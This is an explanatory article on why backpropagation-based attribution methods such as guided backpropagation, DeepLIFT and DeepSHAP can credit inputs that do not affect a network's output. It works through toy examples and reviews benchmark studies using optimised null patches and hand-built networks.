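# Why backpropagation-based attribution methods can credit irrelevant inputs

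## What do these methods measure, and when is an input irrelevant?

Feature attribution is the task of dividing one output of a neural network among the inputs that led to it. An attribution method takes a trained network and one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a number, called an attribution score, for every pixel or word. For photographs, the scores are usually displayed as an image called a saliency map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network, and experts can compare them with what they know of the subject. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew such maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina. They also found a design flaw in a chemistry network after noticing that several atoms with different neighbours had identical scores.

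The attribution methods that need the least computation calculate all the scores in a backward pass, from the output to the inputs, much as training computes gradients. Many of them modify the rule for computing gradients, either to produce sharper images or to correct a known flaw of the gradient. As a result, several of these methods can give high scores to inputs that have no effect on the output. Someone who trusts these scores will wrongly think that the network relies on those inputs. Whether a score is wrong in this way depends on what the method is meant to measure and on what "irrelevant" means, and people use that word for four different situations.

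### A small network and its gradient

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network, this function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with a negative sum is called "off". The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution is usually computed for one logit.

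Two inputs and two hidden units are enough to show the arithmetic:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), y = 3h₁ − h₂

At x = (2, 1), the hidden units h₁ and h₂ equal 3 and 2, and the logit y is 7. The gradient with respect to x₁ is the rate at which y changes when x₁ changes slightly and x₂ stays fixed. To compute it, we multiply the weights along each path from x₁ to y and add the products. The path through h₁ gives 1 × 3 = 3 and the path through h₂ gives 2 × (−1) = −2, so the gradient is 1. For x₂, the products are 3 and 1, so the gradient is 4.

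In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the gradient of larger networks the same way, as a sum over all paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so an off unit removes its paths from the sum. At x = (0, 1), for instance, h₂ is off and the gradient becomes (3, 3). Biases are not part of the products, so they affect the gradient only by switching units on or off.

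### What each method tries to measure

The direct way to find an input's effect is to remove it and run the network again. This takes one run per input, and Ancona and colleagues mention methods of this kind that need hours for a single image. A single backward pass computes all the scores, however many inputs there are, but Ancona and colleagues consider these scores less clearly connected to a change in the output.

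The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes around the actual input. Simonyan and colleagues used its absolute value in 2013 for the first saliency maps of image classifiers. Gradient times input multiplies each input's gradient by its value to estimate the input's total contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor's capital, modeled as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two funds. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second fund. If the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first fund and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

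In a nonlinear network, the gradient at one point can be a misleading measure of how much an input contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input that represents "nothing there", such as a black image. For each input feature, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

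Three other methods also use a single backward pass but change its rule. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, is meant to show the parts of an image that excite a unit, and it discards negative signals at every ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until the whole amount is distributed over the inputs. DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the logit and its value at the reference. In place of each slope, it uses a multiplier, the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT's basic rule and one common form of LRP are still sums over paths, like the gradient, but with a different number in place of each slope. If all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, that form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient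 times input.

SHAP has a different origin. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn a payoff together could share it fairly. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the set S take part, and let n be the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes on joining S. The first is a weight, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain it as a probability: if the players arrive in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. For a network, the players are the inputs and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others are absent. In the small network above, with (0, 0) as reference, switching on x₁ first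 takes the output from 0 to 3, and x₂ then takes it to 7. In the other order x₂ adds 3 and x₁ adds 4. Each input therefore has the Shapley value 3.5.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named attribution by Shapley values SHAP and proved that it is the only solution within a broad class of methods that has a certain set of desirable properties. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways. DeepSHAP therefore approximates the values in a backward pass, using DeepLIFT's multipliers and one or more references.

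### Completeness and the null-input axiom

Even on two inputs and two hidden units, four of these measures disagree. At x = (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one, they give:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10/3 | 11/3 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7 |

The output is 7 at the input and 0 at the reference. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to this difference, as they do for integrated gradients and the Shapley value. The scores from gradient times input add up to only 6 here because they omit the 1 contributed by the bias of h₂ (the bias, −1, times the output weight, −1).

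Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Methods also disagree widely on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where two methods' rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. So a difference from the Shapley value, or from any other method, does not by itself show that a method is wrong.

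We can judge the scores of irrelevant inputs more firmly. An input is null if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. The null-input axiom requires such an input to score exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this axiom Sensitivity(b), while game theory and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) call it "dummy". All four measures in the table satisfy it. The slope in the direction of a null input is zero everywhere, so its product with the input and its average along a line are also zero. The Shapley value is zero too, because it averages the changes that an input makes to the output, and a null input makes none.

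For the Shapley value, this last step holds if absent inputs are set to reference values. It can fail in versions that instead average the output over the likely values of the absent inputs, given the inputs that are present. Suppose f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both average zero. Knowing x₂ is then enough to determine the output, so these versions give x₂ a Shapley value of x₁/2 even though the function never uses it. Sarpong and Commey report a standing dispute over which version to use. Janzing and colleagues object that using such scores confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues reply that replacing inputs one at a time tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data. For a question about the function alone, the version with reference values is the right one, and DeepSHAP approximates it.

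A method can satisfy completeness on every image and still credit irrelevant inputs. For example, if f = x₁ and the reference is zero, scores of x₁ + 5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂ add up correctly, but they are wrong because f doesn't use x₂.

### Inputs without a path and inputs whose paths cancel

The simplest irrelevant input has no path to the output. Examples are a second input x₂ that feeds no unit in the network y = ReLU(x₁), and a pixel in a margin that the network crops off before its first layer. The gradient is a sum over paths, so for such an input it has no terms and is zero. The modified rules also pass scores back only along connections, so they all give the input exactly zero, and testing them on it cannot reveal a faulty rule. For any rule that passes scores back in proportion to the weights, a connection with weight zero is equivalent to no connection.

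It is different when paths exist and their effects cancel. Take

y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

Two paths run from x₂ to y through two separate hidden units. For a positive x₂ their products are 1 and −1; for a negative x₂ both units are off. The output never depends on x₂, which is therefore a null input, but the network carries its value all the way to the last layer and only there subtracts it from itself. The gradient is zero because it adds the same two terms with the same signs. (There is a technical exception at the kink of a ReLU. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere, but software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 reports a gradient of −1 at x = 0.)

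A real network may not contain such a neat pair of units. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs can represent the same function with several different sets of weights, and that training may end at any of them, depending on where it started. An input that doesn't affect the output may have zero weight in one set and large weights whose effects cancel in another.

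They conclude that scores should not depend on such accidents and add another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. A method that satisfies this axiom and gives zero to unconnected inputs also satisfies the null-input axiom. If a network ignores x₂, we can fix x₂ at any constant, fold its contributions into the first-layer biases and cut its connections. The new network computes the same function, and the method gives x₂ a score of zero there, so it must also give x₂ zero in the original network. A backward rule that gives zero to unconnected inputs but credits a null input therefore violates implementation invariance as well.

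The reverse does not follow. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both yield 1, but DeepLIFT divides this into 1.5 and −0.5 for f and into 2 and −1 for g. LRP's scores also differ between f and g. Both inputs affect the output, so neither method credits an irrelevant input here, but the division of credit is arbitrary. The example shows that DeepLIFT and LRP lack the property that makes the gradient safe. Integrated gradients have this property because they use only gradients of the function.

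The score of a cancelling input stays at zero because the backward pass reproduces every term of the sum. A rule that drops one of two opposite terms, or scales them by different amounts, leaves a remainder, which appears on the map as credit. Guided backpropagation drops terms when it discards negative signals. DeepLIFT can scale them differently because its multipliers depend on how far each unit has moved from its reference value, and the units on two paths may have moved by different amounts.

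### Patches that are null only as a group

Single pixels rarely mean much, so experiments often use patches. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as a group of pixels together with their particular values. Removing a feature means replacing those values with reference values, in this case random noise. A feature is null for an output if removing it never changes that output, whichever other features are present. With n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations to check, so an image with two patches needs only two checks, one with the other patch present and one with it absent.

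This definition treats the patch as one player, so the pixels inside it need not be null. Suppose a patch consists of two pixels, p₁ and p₂, and the output is q + p₁ − p₂, where q is another patch. If the pixel values are (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), removing the patch leaves the output unchanged whether or not q is present, so the patch is null. But removing p₁ alone lowers the output by 1, and removing p₂ alone raises it by 1. The patch is also null only for some pixel values. At (1, 0), it would raise the output by 1.

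In this example, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the exact Shapley values of the two pixels are all (1, −1). These scores are correct for the pixels, and their sum, zero, is correct for the patch. But a saliency map of absolute values will show two bright pixels in a patch that has no effect on the output, and a test that sums absolute values will give a total of 2 instead of 0. High scores inside a null patch are therefore weaker evidence of error than a high score on a null input. Before concluding that the method is wrong, one has to know whether the individual pixels matter and whether positive and negative scores could cancel.

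A method can also assign zero to an input that matters. Khakzar and colleagues describe an image with two copies of a feature, either of which suffices for the output. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) behaves this way at (1, 1), where the output is 1 and drops to 0 only if both inputs are set to 0. The gradient there is (0, 0), and removing one input at a time also gives (0, 0). Yet neither input is null, because each raises the output from 0 to 1 when the other is absent. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. The definition includes the phrase "every possible combination" because testing each copy only against the full image would make both appear irrelevant.

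### Inputs that the model uses though they carry no signal

An input can also be irrelevant to the target and still affect the model's output. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014). The label z is 1 or −1. One sensor records the label with noise added, x₁ = z + η, and a second records the noise alone, x₂ = η. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1 to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

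When z = 1 and η = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 4. The model depends on x₂ as much as on x₁, so the gradient and the Shapley value correctly describe the model when they give x₂ a nonzero score. By contrast, a backward pass gives false credit when it assigns a score to an input that doesn't affect the output, or to a patch that has no effect as a whole.

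Wilming and colleagues do count credit for a suppressor as a failure, because they consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They take this criterion from an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). They derive the scores of many methods for a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear model then weights x₂ by −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. Whenever c is not zero, x₂ receives a non-zero score from the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input. Trusting only the highest scores does not help, because the suppressor can have the larger weight. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, its weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input in absolute value.

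A few methods in their analysis give the suppressor exactly zero. One is the "pattern" that Haufe and colleagues proposed, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example with two sensors, the output is z and the noise is independent of z, so their covariance is zero. The methods that succeed all use statistics of the training data. No method that has only the network and a single image could do the same, because the function x₁ − x₂ is not enough to tell that x₂ is noise.

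For some purposes, only the question about the data matters. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a high score for a protected attribute such as sex does not prove that a model bases its predictions on that attribute, because the model may only be using it to remove variation tied to sex from its other inputs. In that case, the score correctly describes the function, but someone who reads it as evidence of discrimination draws the wrong conclusion.

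## Do these methods credit inputs known not to matter?

To test a method for false credit, we need inputs that certainly have no effect on the output. These are hard to identify in a trained image classifier. People can draw a box around the object in a photograph, but the network may rely on the background instead. The same problem can arise with artificial images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when they tested the shapes separately, it classified the edge shapes correctly and did no better than guessing on the central ones. Anyone who assumed that the network used both shapes would have wrongly rejected a saliency map that credited only the edge shape.

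Two experiments avoid this problem. Khakzar and colleagues constructed image patches that barely change one output of a trained network. Zhang and colleagues constructed the networks too, setting every weight by hand. DeepSHAP scores worst of nine methods on the constructed patches but nearly perfectly on one of the hand-built networks.

### Patches optimised to have no effect

Khakzar and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from an image of random noise and added two patches. Patch p drives the output for a randomly chosen class a. Patch n drives the output for another class, b, but should leave the output for class a as it was. Let Φ(S) be the output for class a when the noise image contains the patches in S. With the network's weights fixed, they searched for the patch n that minimises

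L_b(n) + [Φ({p, n}) − Φ({p})]² + [Φ({n}) − Φ({})]²

The term L_b is small when n strongly drives class b. Without it, the search could return more noise. The two squared terms penalise any effect of n on class a, with p present and with p absent.

Searching over pixel values directly tends to end in poor solutions, so they generated each patch with a small untrained network and adjusted that network's weights instead. They also moved the patches around during the search so that the result would not depend on their position. The search stopped when removing the null patch changed the output by less than a set threshold. Over 1,000 images, the remaining change averaged 7% of the output, so the patches are only approximately null.

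They then computed saliency maps for class a on 1,000 such images. Besides the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, they tested five other methods:

- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, in which each unit responds to one region of the image. It weights the activations there by gradients and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.
- GradCAM++ combines activations by a different rule and also works on earlier layers.
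- FullGrad adds up gradients and bias terms from all layers.
- IBA (information bottleneck attribution) replaces parts of a hidden layer with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction.
- Extremal perturbation searches the image itself for the smallest region that preserves the output.

The table gives their results for the null patch and for three related experiments, described below. Lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

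| Method | Null patch | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Two sufficient patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 | −0.130 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
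| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |

The four methods with the worst null-patch scores all pass a signal back to the input or to early layers. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that DeepSHAP fails because it inherits DeepLIFT's backward pass, and that FullGrad fails because of early-layer gradients. These are guesses based on the pattern of results, because the experiment compares whole methods, which differ in many ways, and never changes the backward rule alone.

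### What a score of 1.03 can mean

Khakzar and colleagues define the null-patch score as the credit given to the null patch divided by the total credit. This ratio cannot exceed 1 if no attribution score is negative, so DeepSHAP's value of 1.03 needs an explanation. The printed formula doesn't provide one, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. Its numerator uses the pixels of the relevant patch, which would make a high value good, but the text and table treat a low value as good.

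They may have added up positive and negative scores with their signs. A value of 1.03 would then mean that the scores in the rest of the image, including the patch that drives class a, total about −3% of the null patch's credit. That would be strange in a typical image. But the reported value is an average of 1,000 ratios, and a few images in which positive and negative scores nearly cancel would be enough to distort it.

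The number more likely compares the null patch with the relevant patch, so that 1 stands for equal credit. In the preprint, Khakzar and colleagues write that the metric considers only the patches and not the background. In the conference version, they add that they use the background for scaling, but they don't give a formula. The results for FullGrad also favour this reading. Its maps for two different classes are almost the same, as the second column shows, so it can hardly distinguish a relevant patch from a null one and should give both about the same credit. If the number were the null patch's share of the total, FullGrad could then score about 0.5 at most, but it scores 1.00.

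If this inference is correct, DeepSHAP credits the null patch about as much as the relevant one, and integrated gradients credits it about half as much. A blank map, with the same score for every pixel, would also get a value of about 1 if the patches are the same size. A row for a blank or random map would have settled the question, but the table doesn't include one.

### Do the maps change with the class?

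A method that credits everything conspicuous in an image should produce similar maps for different classes. Khakzar and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the experiment with two patches and two classes, each patch drives its own class and has little effect on the other class's output while the other patch is present. They computed a map for each class and took the smaller of the two scores at every pixel of both patches. To get the overlap, they added up these scores and divided the sum by the total credit the patches received for their own classes. The overlap is 0 if the credit moves entirely from one patch to the other and 1 if the maps are identical.

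Noise alone could produce the overlaps of 0.507 for DeepSHAP and 0.469 for the gradient, even though they suggest that about half of the credit moves. If the scores in the two maps were independent and exponentially distributed with the same mean, the smaller score at each pixel would average half that mean. The overlap would then be 0.5 even if each patch received the same total credit for both classes. So these overlaps don't show whether the two methods respond to the class or are only noisy.

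In the experiment with one patch and two classes, each image contains a single patch that drives class a and is null for class b. Khakzar and colleagues measured how strongly the map for each class emphasises the patch relative to its surroundings, and correlated the two measurements over all images. Only GradCAM (0.050) and IBA (0.295) have low correlations. Extremal perturbation, the best method on the null patch, has a correlation of 0.759. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removal highlight the only pattern in the image, even when it is evidence for a different class. The correlation does not measure how much credit the patch receives, because the emphasis in two maps can rise and fall together from image to image even if one map gives the patch far less credit than the other.

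The last column of the table gives the correlation between the credit assigned to two patches in images where either patch is enough to produce the output. Guided backpropagation has by far the highest correlation, 0.703. Khakzar and colleagues advise against taking this as a success, because a method that credits every pattern will also credit both patches. Extremal perturbation has the lowest correlation because it looks for the smallest sufficient region, so it tends to select one patch and drop the other.

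GradCAM++ and IBA can start from different layers. Khakzar and colleagues repeated the first three experiments at four depths of a ResNet, a standard image network. Layer 1 is nearest to the image. Lower values are better.

| Method and experiment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM++, null patch | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| GradCAM++, two patches, two classes | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
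| GradCAM++, one patch, two classes | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| IBA, null patch | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches, two classes | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch, two classes | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |

Moving GradCAM++ from layer 4 to layer 3 raises its null-patch score from 0.453 to 0.815. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the layer changes. Changing the layer affects IBA much less, and with a single patch IBA is worst at layer 4. The table supports the advice to apply GradCAM++ to deep layers, but it does not show that every method gets worse at layers closer to the input.

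### Counting white pixels with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know exactly which pixels a network uses, so they designed networks for simple tasks and calculated the weights themselves. One network counts white pixels. Its input is a black image with four irregular patches. Each pixel in a patch is equally likely to be white or black. Ten convolutional layers add up the white pixels. Seven more layers divide the count by 30 and output the remainder, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. The network has 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small ResNet.

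ReLU units can do this arithmetic exactly on whole numbers. For example, ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference between two consecutive steps of this kind is 1 for a single value of x and 0 for all others. The later layers use this to detect and remove every full 30 from the count.

Changing any white pixel to black changes the output, and all white pixels have the same effect, so Zhang and colleagues define the correct score as 1 for each white pixel and 0 for each black one. They rate a map by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's credit that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average size of the scores on relevant pixels after scaling the largest score to 1. Both can be computed ignoring the signs of the scores. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

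LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients have the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images. Guided backpropagation has high recall on most images but lower precision, because it also credits black pixels inside the patches. GradCAM, extremal perturbation and IBA had the best scores on the null patches, but here they do worse than guided backpropagation and rank above only random and constant maps. Their maps are too coarse to separate a white pixel from the black one beside it, which matters when the correct answer is a set of single pixels but not when it is a whole patch.

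The network's design can explain guided backpropagation's error, though Zhang and colleagues do not give this explanation. Turning a black pixel white would raise the count, so the plain gradient should credit these pixels too. Black pixels outside the patches probably get no credit because they feed units whose input is exactly zero, where software sets the ReLU's slope to zero. If so, the result provides little evidence about the rule that distinguishes guided backpropagation from the gradient.

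DeepSHAP was almost certain to pass this test. The reference is a black image, and DeepLIFT's rule multiplies each input's distance from the reference by a multiplier, so black pixels always score zero. The white pixels affect the output only through their count, so by completeness DeepSHAP must assign the whole output to that count, however the later layers work. Zhang and colleagues describe versions of the counting layers with uniform and non-uniform weights. If the weights are uniform, the layers add up the pixels, and each white pixel receives an equal share. The few failures may be images whose count is a multiple of 30, because the output then equals the output at the reference and there is nothing to distribute.

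### Colours, signs and the wrong reference

Zhang and colleagues built a harder test from coloured images. Each image has four patches on a dark grey background (20, 20, 20), and each pixel in a patch is either the patch's colour or the background colour. The network detects the four colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the probability that each colour is the most frequent. The correct score is 1 for pixels of the most frequent colour, −1 for pixels of the other colours, because they lower that colour's probability, and 0 for background pixels.

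The network also contains extra units that imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. These units respond to any colour other than the four and the background, and their random connections disturb the counts. They respond even to black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same as the background.

Integrated gradients have an F1 score below 0.5 when the reference is black, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a failure, but they pass when the reference is the true background. Black activates the extra units, so changing a pixel from black to the background color changes the output, and the method gives the background random positive and negative scores. These scores may be correct for a comparison with black, but they are useless to someone who chose black to mean "nothing there".

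With black as the reference, DeepSHAP passes if signs are ignored, but when the scores must also have the right sign, it fails for the positive pixels and for the negative pixels taken separately. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour often receive opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of signs in maps for VGG16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, but could not know which signs were correct there.

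Passing the test also guarantees little. A map that gives every relevant pixel the full score but puts two thirds of its total credit on irrelevant pixels has an F1 score of exactly 0.5. Zhang and colleagues intend the test only to prove that a method is unreliable on at least one network, so a pass proves nothing about other networks.

It isn't clear that DeepSHAP's rule causes the sign errors. Zhang and colleagues reran integrated gradients with the true background but report no such run for DeepSHAP, so its errors may come partly from the black reference. They also tested a version that they describe as free of the unseen-colour effect. DeepSHAP moves from last to first of eight methods in that version on insertion, which adds pixels to an empty image in the order of their scores. It moves from sixth to second on Sensitivity-N, which compares the summed scores of randomly chosen pixels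 with the effect of removing them. These results are consistent with the wrong reference being a cause but don't prove it, because the two versions also differ in the weights of the counting layers, and the change of version affects the tests as well as DeepSHAP.

### Why does DeepSHAP fail one test and pass the other?

The two experiments define a correct score differently, which is part of the answer. An example with the pixel-counting network shows the difference. Suppose an image has 20 white pixels in patch A and 30 in patch B, and the rest is black. The total is 50, and the network outputs 20. It still outputs 20 without B, and it outputs 0 with B alone, the same as for a black image. B is therefore a null patch by Khakzar and colleagues' definition, but each of its 30 white pixels deserves full credit by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

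The exact Shapley values are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' position. All 50 white pixels play the same role, so each has the value 20/50 = 0.4. Patch A gets 8 and the null patch gets 12, so an exact calculation would fail the null-patch test badly, with a score of 0.6 as a share of the total or 1.5 as a ratio to patch A. DeepSHAP would fail in the same way because it gives all white pixels equal scores. Adding up the scores with their signs would not help, since none is negative.

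So a high null-patch score does not by itself prove that the backward pass is faulty. But division with a remainder is an unusual function, and nobody knows how much a similar effect contributes to the results on the ImageNet network. In an appendix to his dissertation, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, Khakzar (2023) similarly argues that an ideal classifier would not change its score if a single pixel of an object disappeared, so each pixel's value can be zero while the object's is large. He concludes that the pixels have to be treated as one feature when the question is about the object.

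The reference is another possible cause. Khakzar and colleagues checked that replacing the null patch with noise leaves the output unchanged, but they do not state which reference DeepSHAP and integrated gradients used. A common choice is black. Consider

y = q + ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p)

with p = 1 in the image and p = −1 in the noise. Replacing p with its noise value leaves y unchanged, while replacing it with 0 lowers y by 1. A method with a black reference would correctly give p a score of 1, and the test would count this as an error. The gradient with respect to p is also 1, although it uses no reference at all, because a small change in p does affect the output. That this mismatch inflated DeepSHAP's score is an inference, but the effect of black on integrated gradients in the colour network makes it plausible.

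The networks also differ. In the hand-built colour detector, each first-layer unit receives one colour value from one pixel. When a unit has only one input, DeepLIFT's multiplier times the change in that input exactly equals the change in the unit's output, so opposite terms still cancel. Units in a trained network combine many inputs, and DeepLIFT has to divide each unit's change among them. If DeepLIFT's rule is at fault, we should expect the fault to appear in trained networks. This is also an inference from the designs, because neither study ran the same test on both kinds of network.

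An experiment that needs fairly little computation could separate these explanations. Two patches have only four combinations, so four runs of the network give each patch's exact Shapley value against the noise image. One could then compute DeepSHAP's scores with the same noise image as the reference, sum the signed scores within each patch, and compare these totals with the Shapley values. For Shapley values of single pixels, one can estimate a patch's total by sampling random orders in which the pixels appear. If that estimate were near zero for the null patch while DeepSHAP's total was large, DeepSHAP's approximation would be at fault. Neither study reports this comparison.

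### Objections to both designs

Zhang and colleagues object that the null patches are unlike anything in the training data, and that it is unclear which parts of a generated patch contribute and how. Khakzar and colleagues had already answered the first objection by arguing that an attribution method should describe the function correctly for any input, natural or not. Ashkan Khakzar co-wrote both studies. That argument holds for the question of whether a method can credit a patch that has no effect, but it doesn't establish how often this happens on photographs, where a trained network's units may behave differently than they do on noise. The second objection is more serious, because the test gives a correct answer only for the patch as a whole, not for the pixels inside it.

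Another difficulty, which Khakzar raises in his dissertation, is that most axioms of attribution, including the one about null features, define importance by removal and so favour methods that work by removal. IBA and extremal perturbation both work this way, which may explain some of their good scores. GradCAM does not, so this bias cannot explain its score of 0.135. Khakzar also notes that balancing several goals in one search is difficult, and that testing a property such as completeness would require more complicated goals.

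The hand-built networks avoid the uncertainty about which parts of the input matter, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not fully resemble trained ones and that the study covers no transformers. The networks do provide evidence against judging attribution methods by removing pixels and measuring the change in output. In the pixel-counting network, the ranking by insertion agreed closely with the ranking by correct scores (rank correlation 0.94). In the colour network with the extra units, the correlation was 0.02, because removing pixels there produces unfamiliar colours that change the output whether or not the pixels mattered. Removal tests can therefore contradict tests that use constructed inputs. In Khakzar's example, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients score well on an earlier removal test, yet both credit the null patches.

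More recently, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) returned to networks that learn from data. In *Feature salience*, they trained deep learning models to find out why explanation methods mark some features as important. A feature might get a high score because it carries information about the target, helps to suppress noise, is new at test time, or simply stands out. They conclude that salience matters more than information about the target. Their criterion concerns the data, so a high score for a salient but uninformative feature can still describe the model correctly if the model responds to that feature. Even so, salience might explain some of the results on null patches. A patch optimised to drive class b stands out from the noise around it, and a method that follows strong activations will credit the patch whichever class it is explaining.

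## Why does guided backpropagation highlight inputs whose effects cancel?

When an input's positive effect along one path cancels its negative effect along another, guided backpropagation keeps the positive effect and drops the negative one, so the input gets credit. The rule was designed to produce clear pictures, and dropping negative signals does make them clearer.

### Three rules for passing a ReLU

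Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image excite a given unit deep inside a classifier. They used a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet, which runs the classifier in reverse. It starts from the activation of one unit, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and sends the signal down through transposed copies of the classifier's filters. They treated this signal as a reconstruction of each layer's activity. Activity after a ReLU is never negative, so they reasoned that a valid reconstruction shouldn't be negative either and applied a ReLU to the signal at every step.

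The pictures revealed faults in the first two layers of a leading network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved its accuracy by using smaller filters and moving them in smaller steps. When they covered the part of an image that appeared in a unit's picture, the corresponding filter's activity dropped sharply.

In the same year, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the deconvnet's computation differs from the gradient's mainly at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) then combined the two into guided backpropagation. The network in that paper had no max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. The deconvnet relies on a record of where those maxima were, and without it the pictures for higher layers showed no recognisable structure. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures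 with or without max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals because those signals belong to units that reduce the activation being visualised. They acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU unit, R the backward signal that arrives from above, and T the signal that the rule passes on:

- Gradient: T = R if z > 0, otherwise 0.
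- Deconvnet: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: T = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

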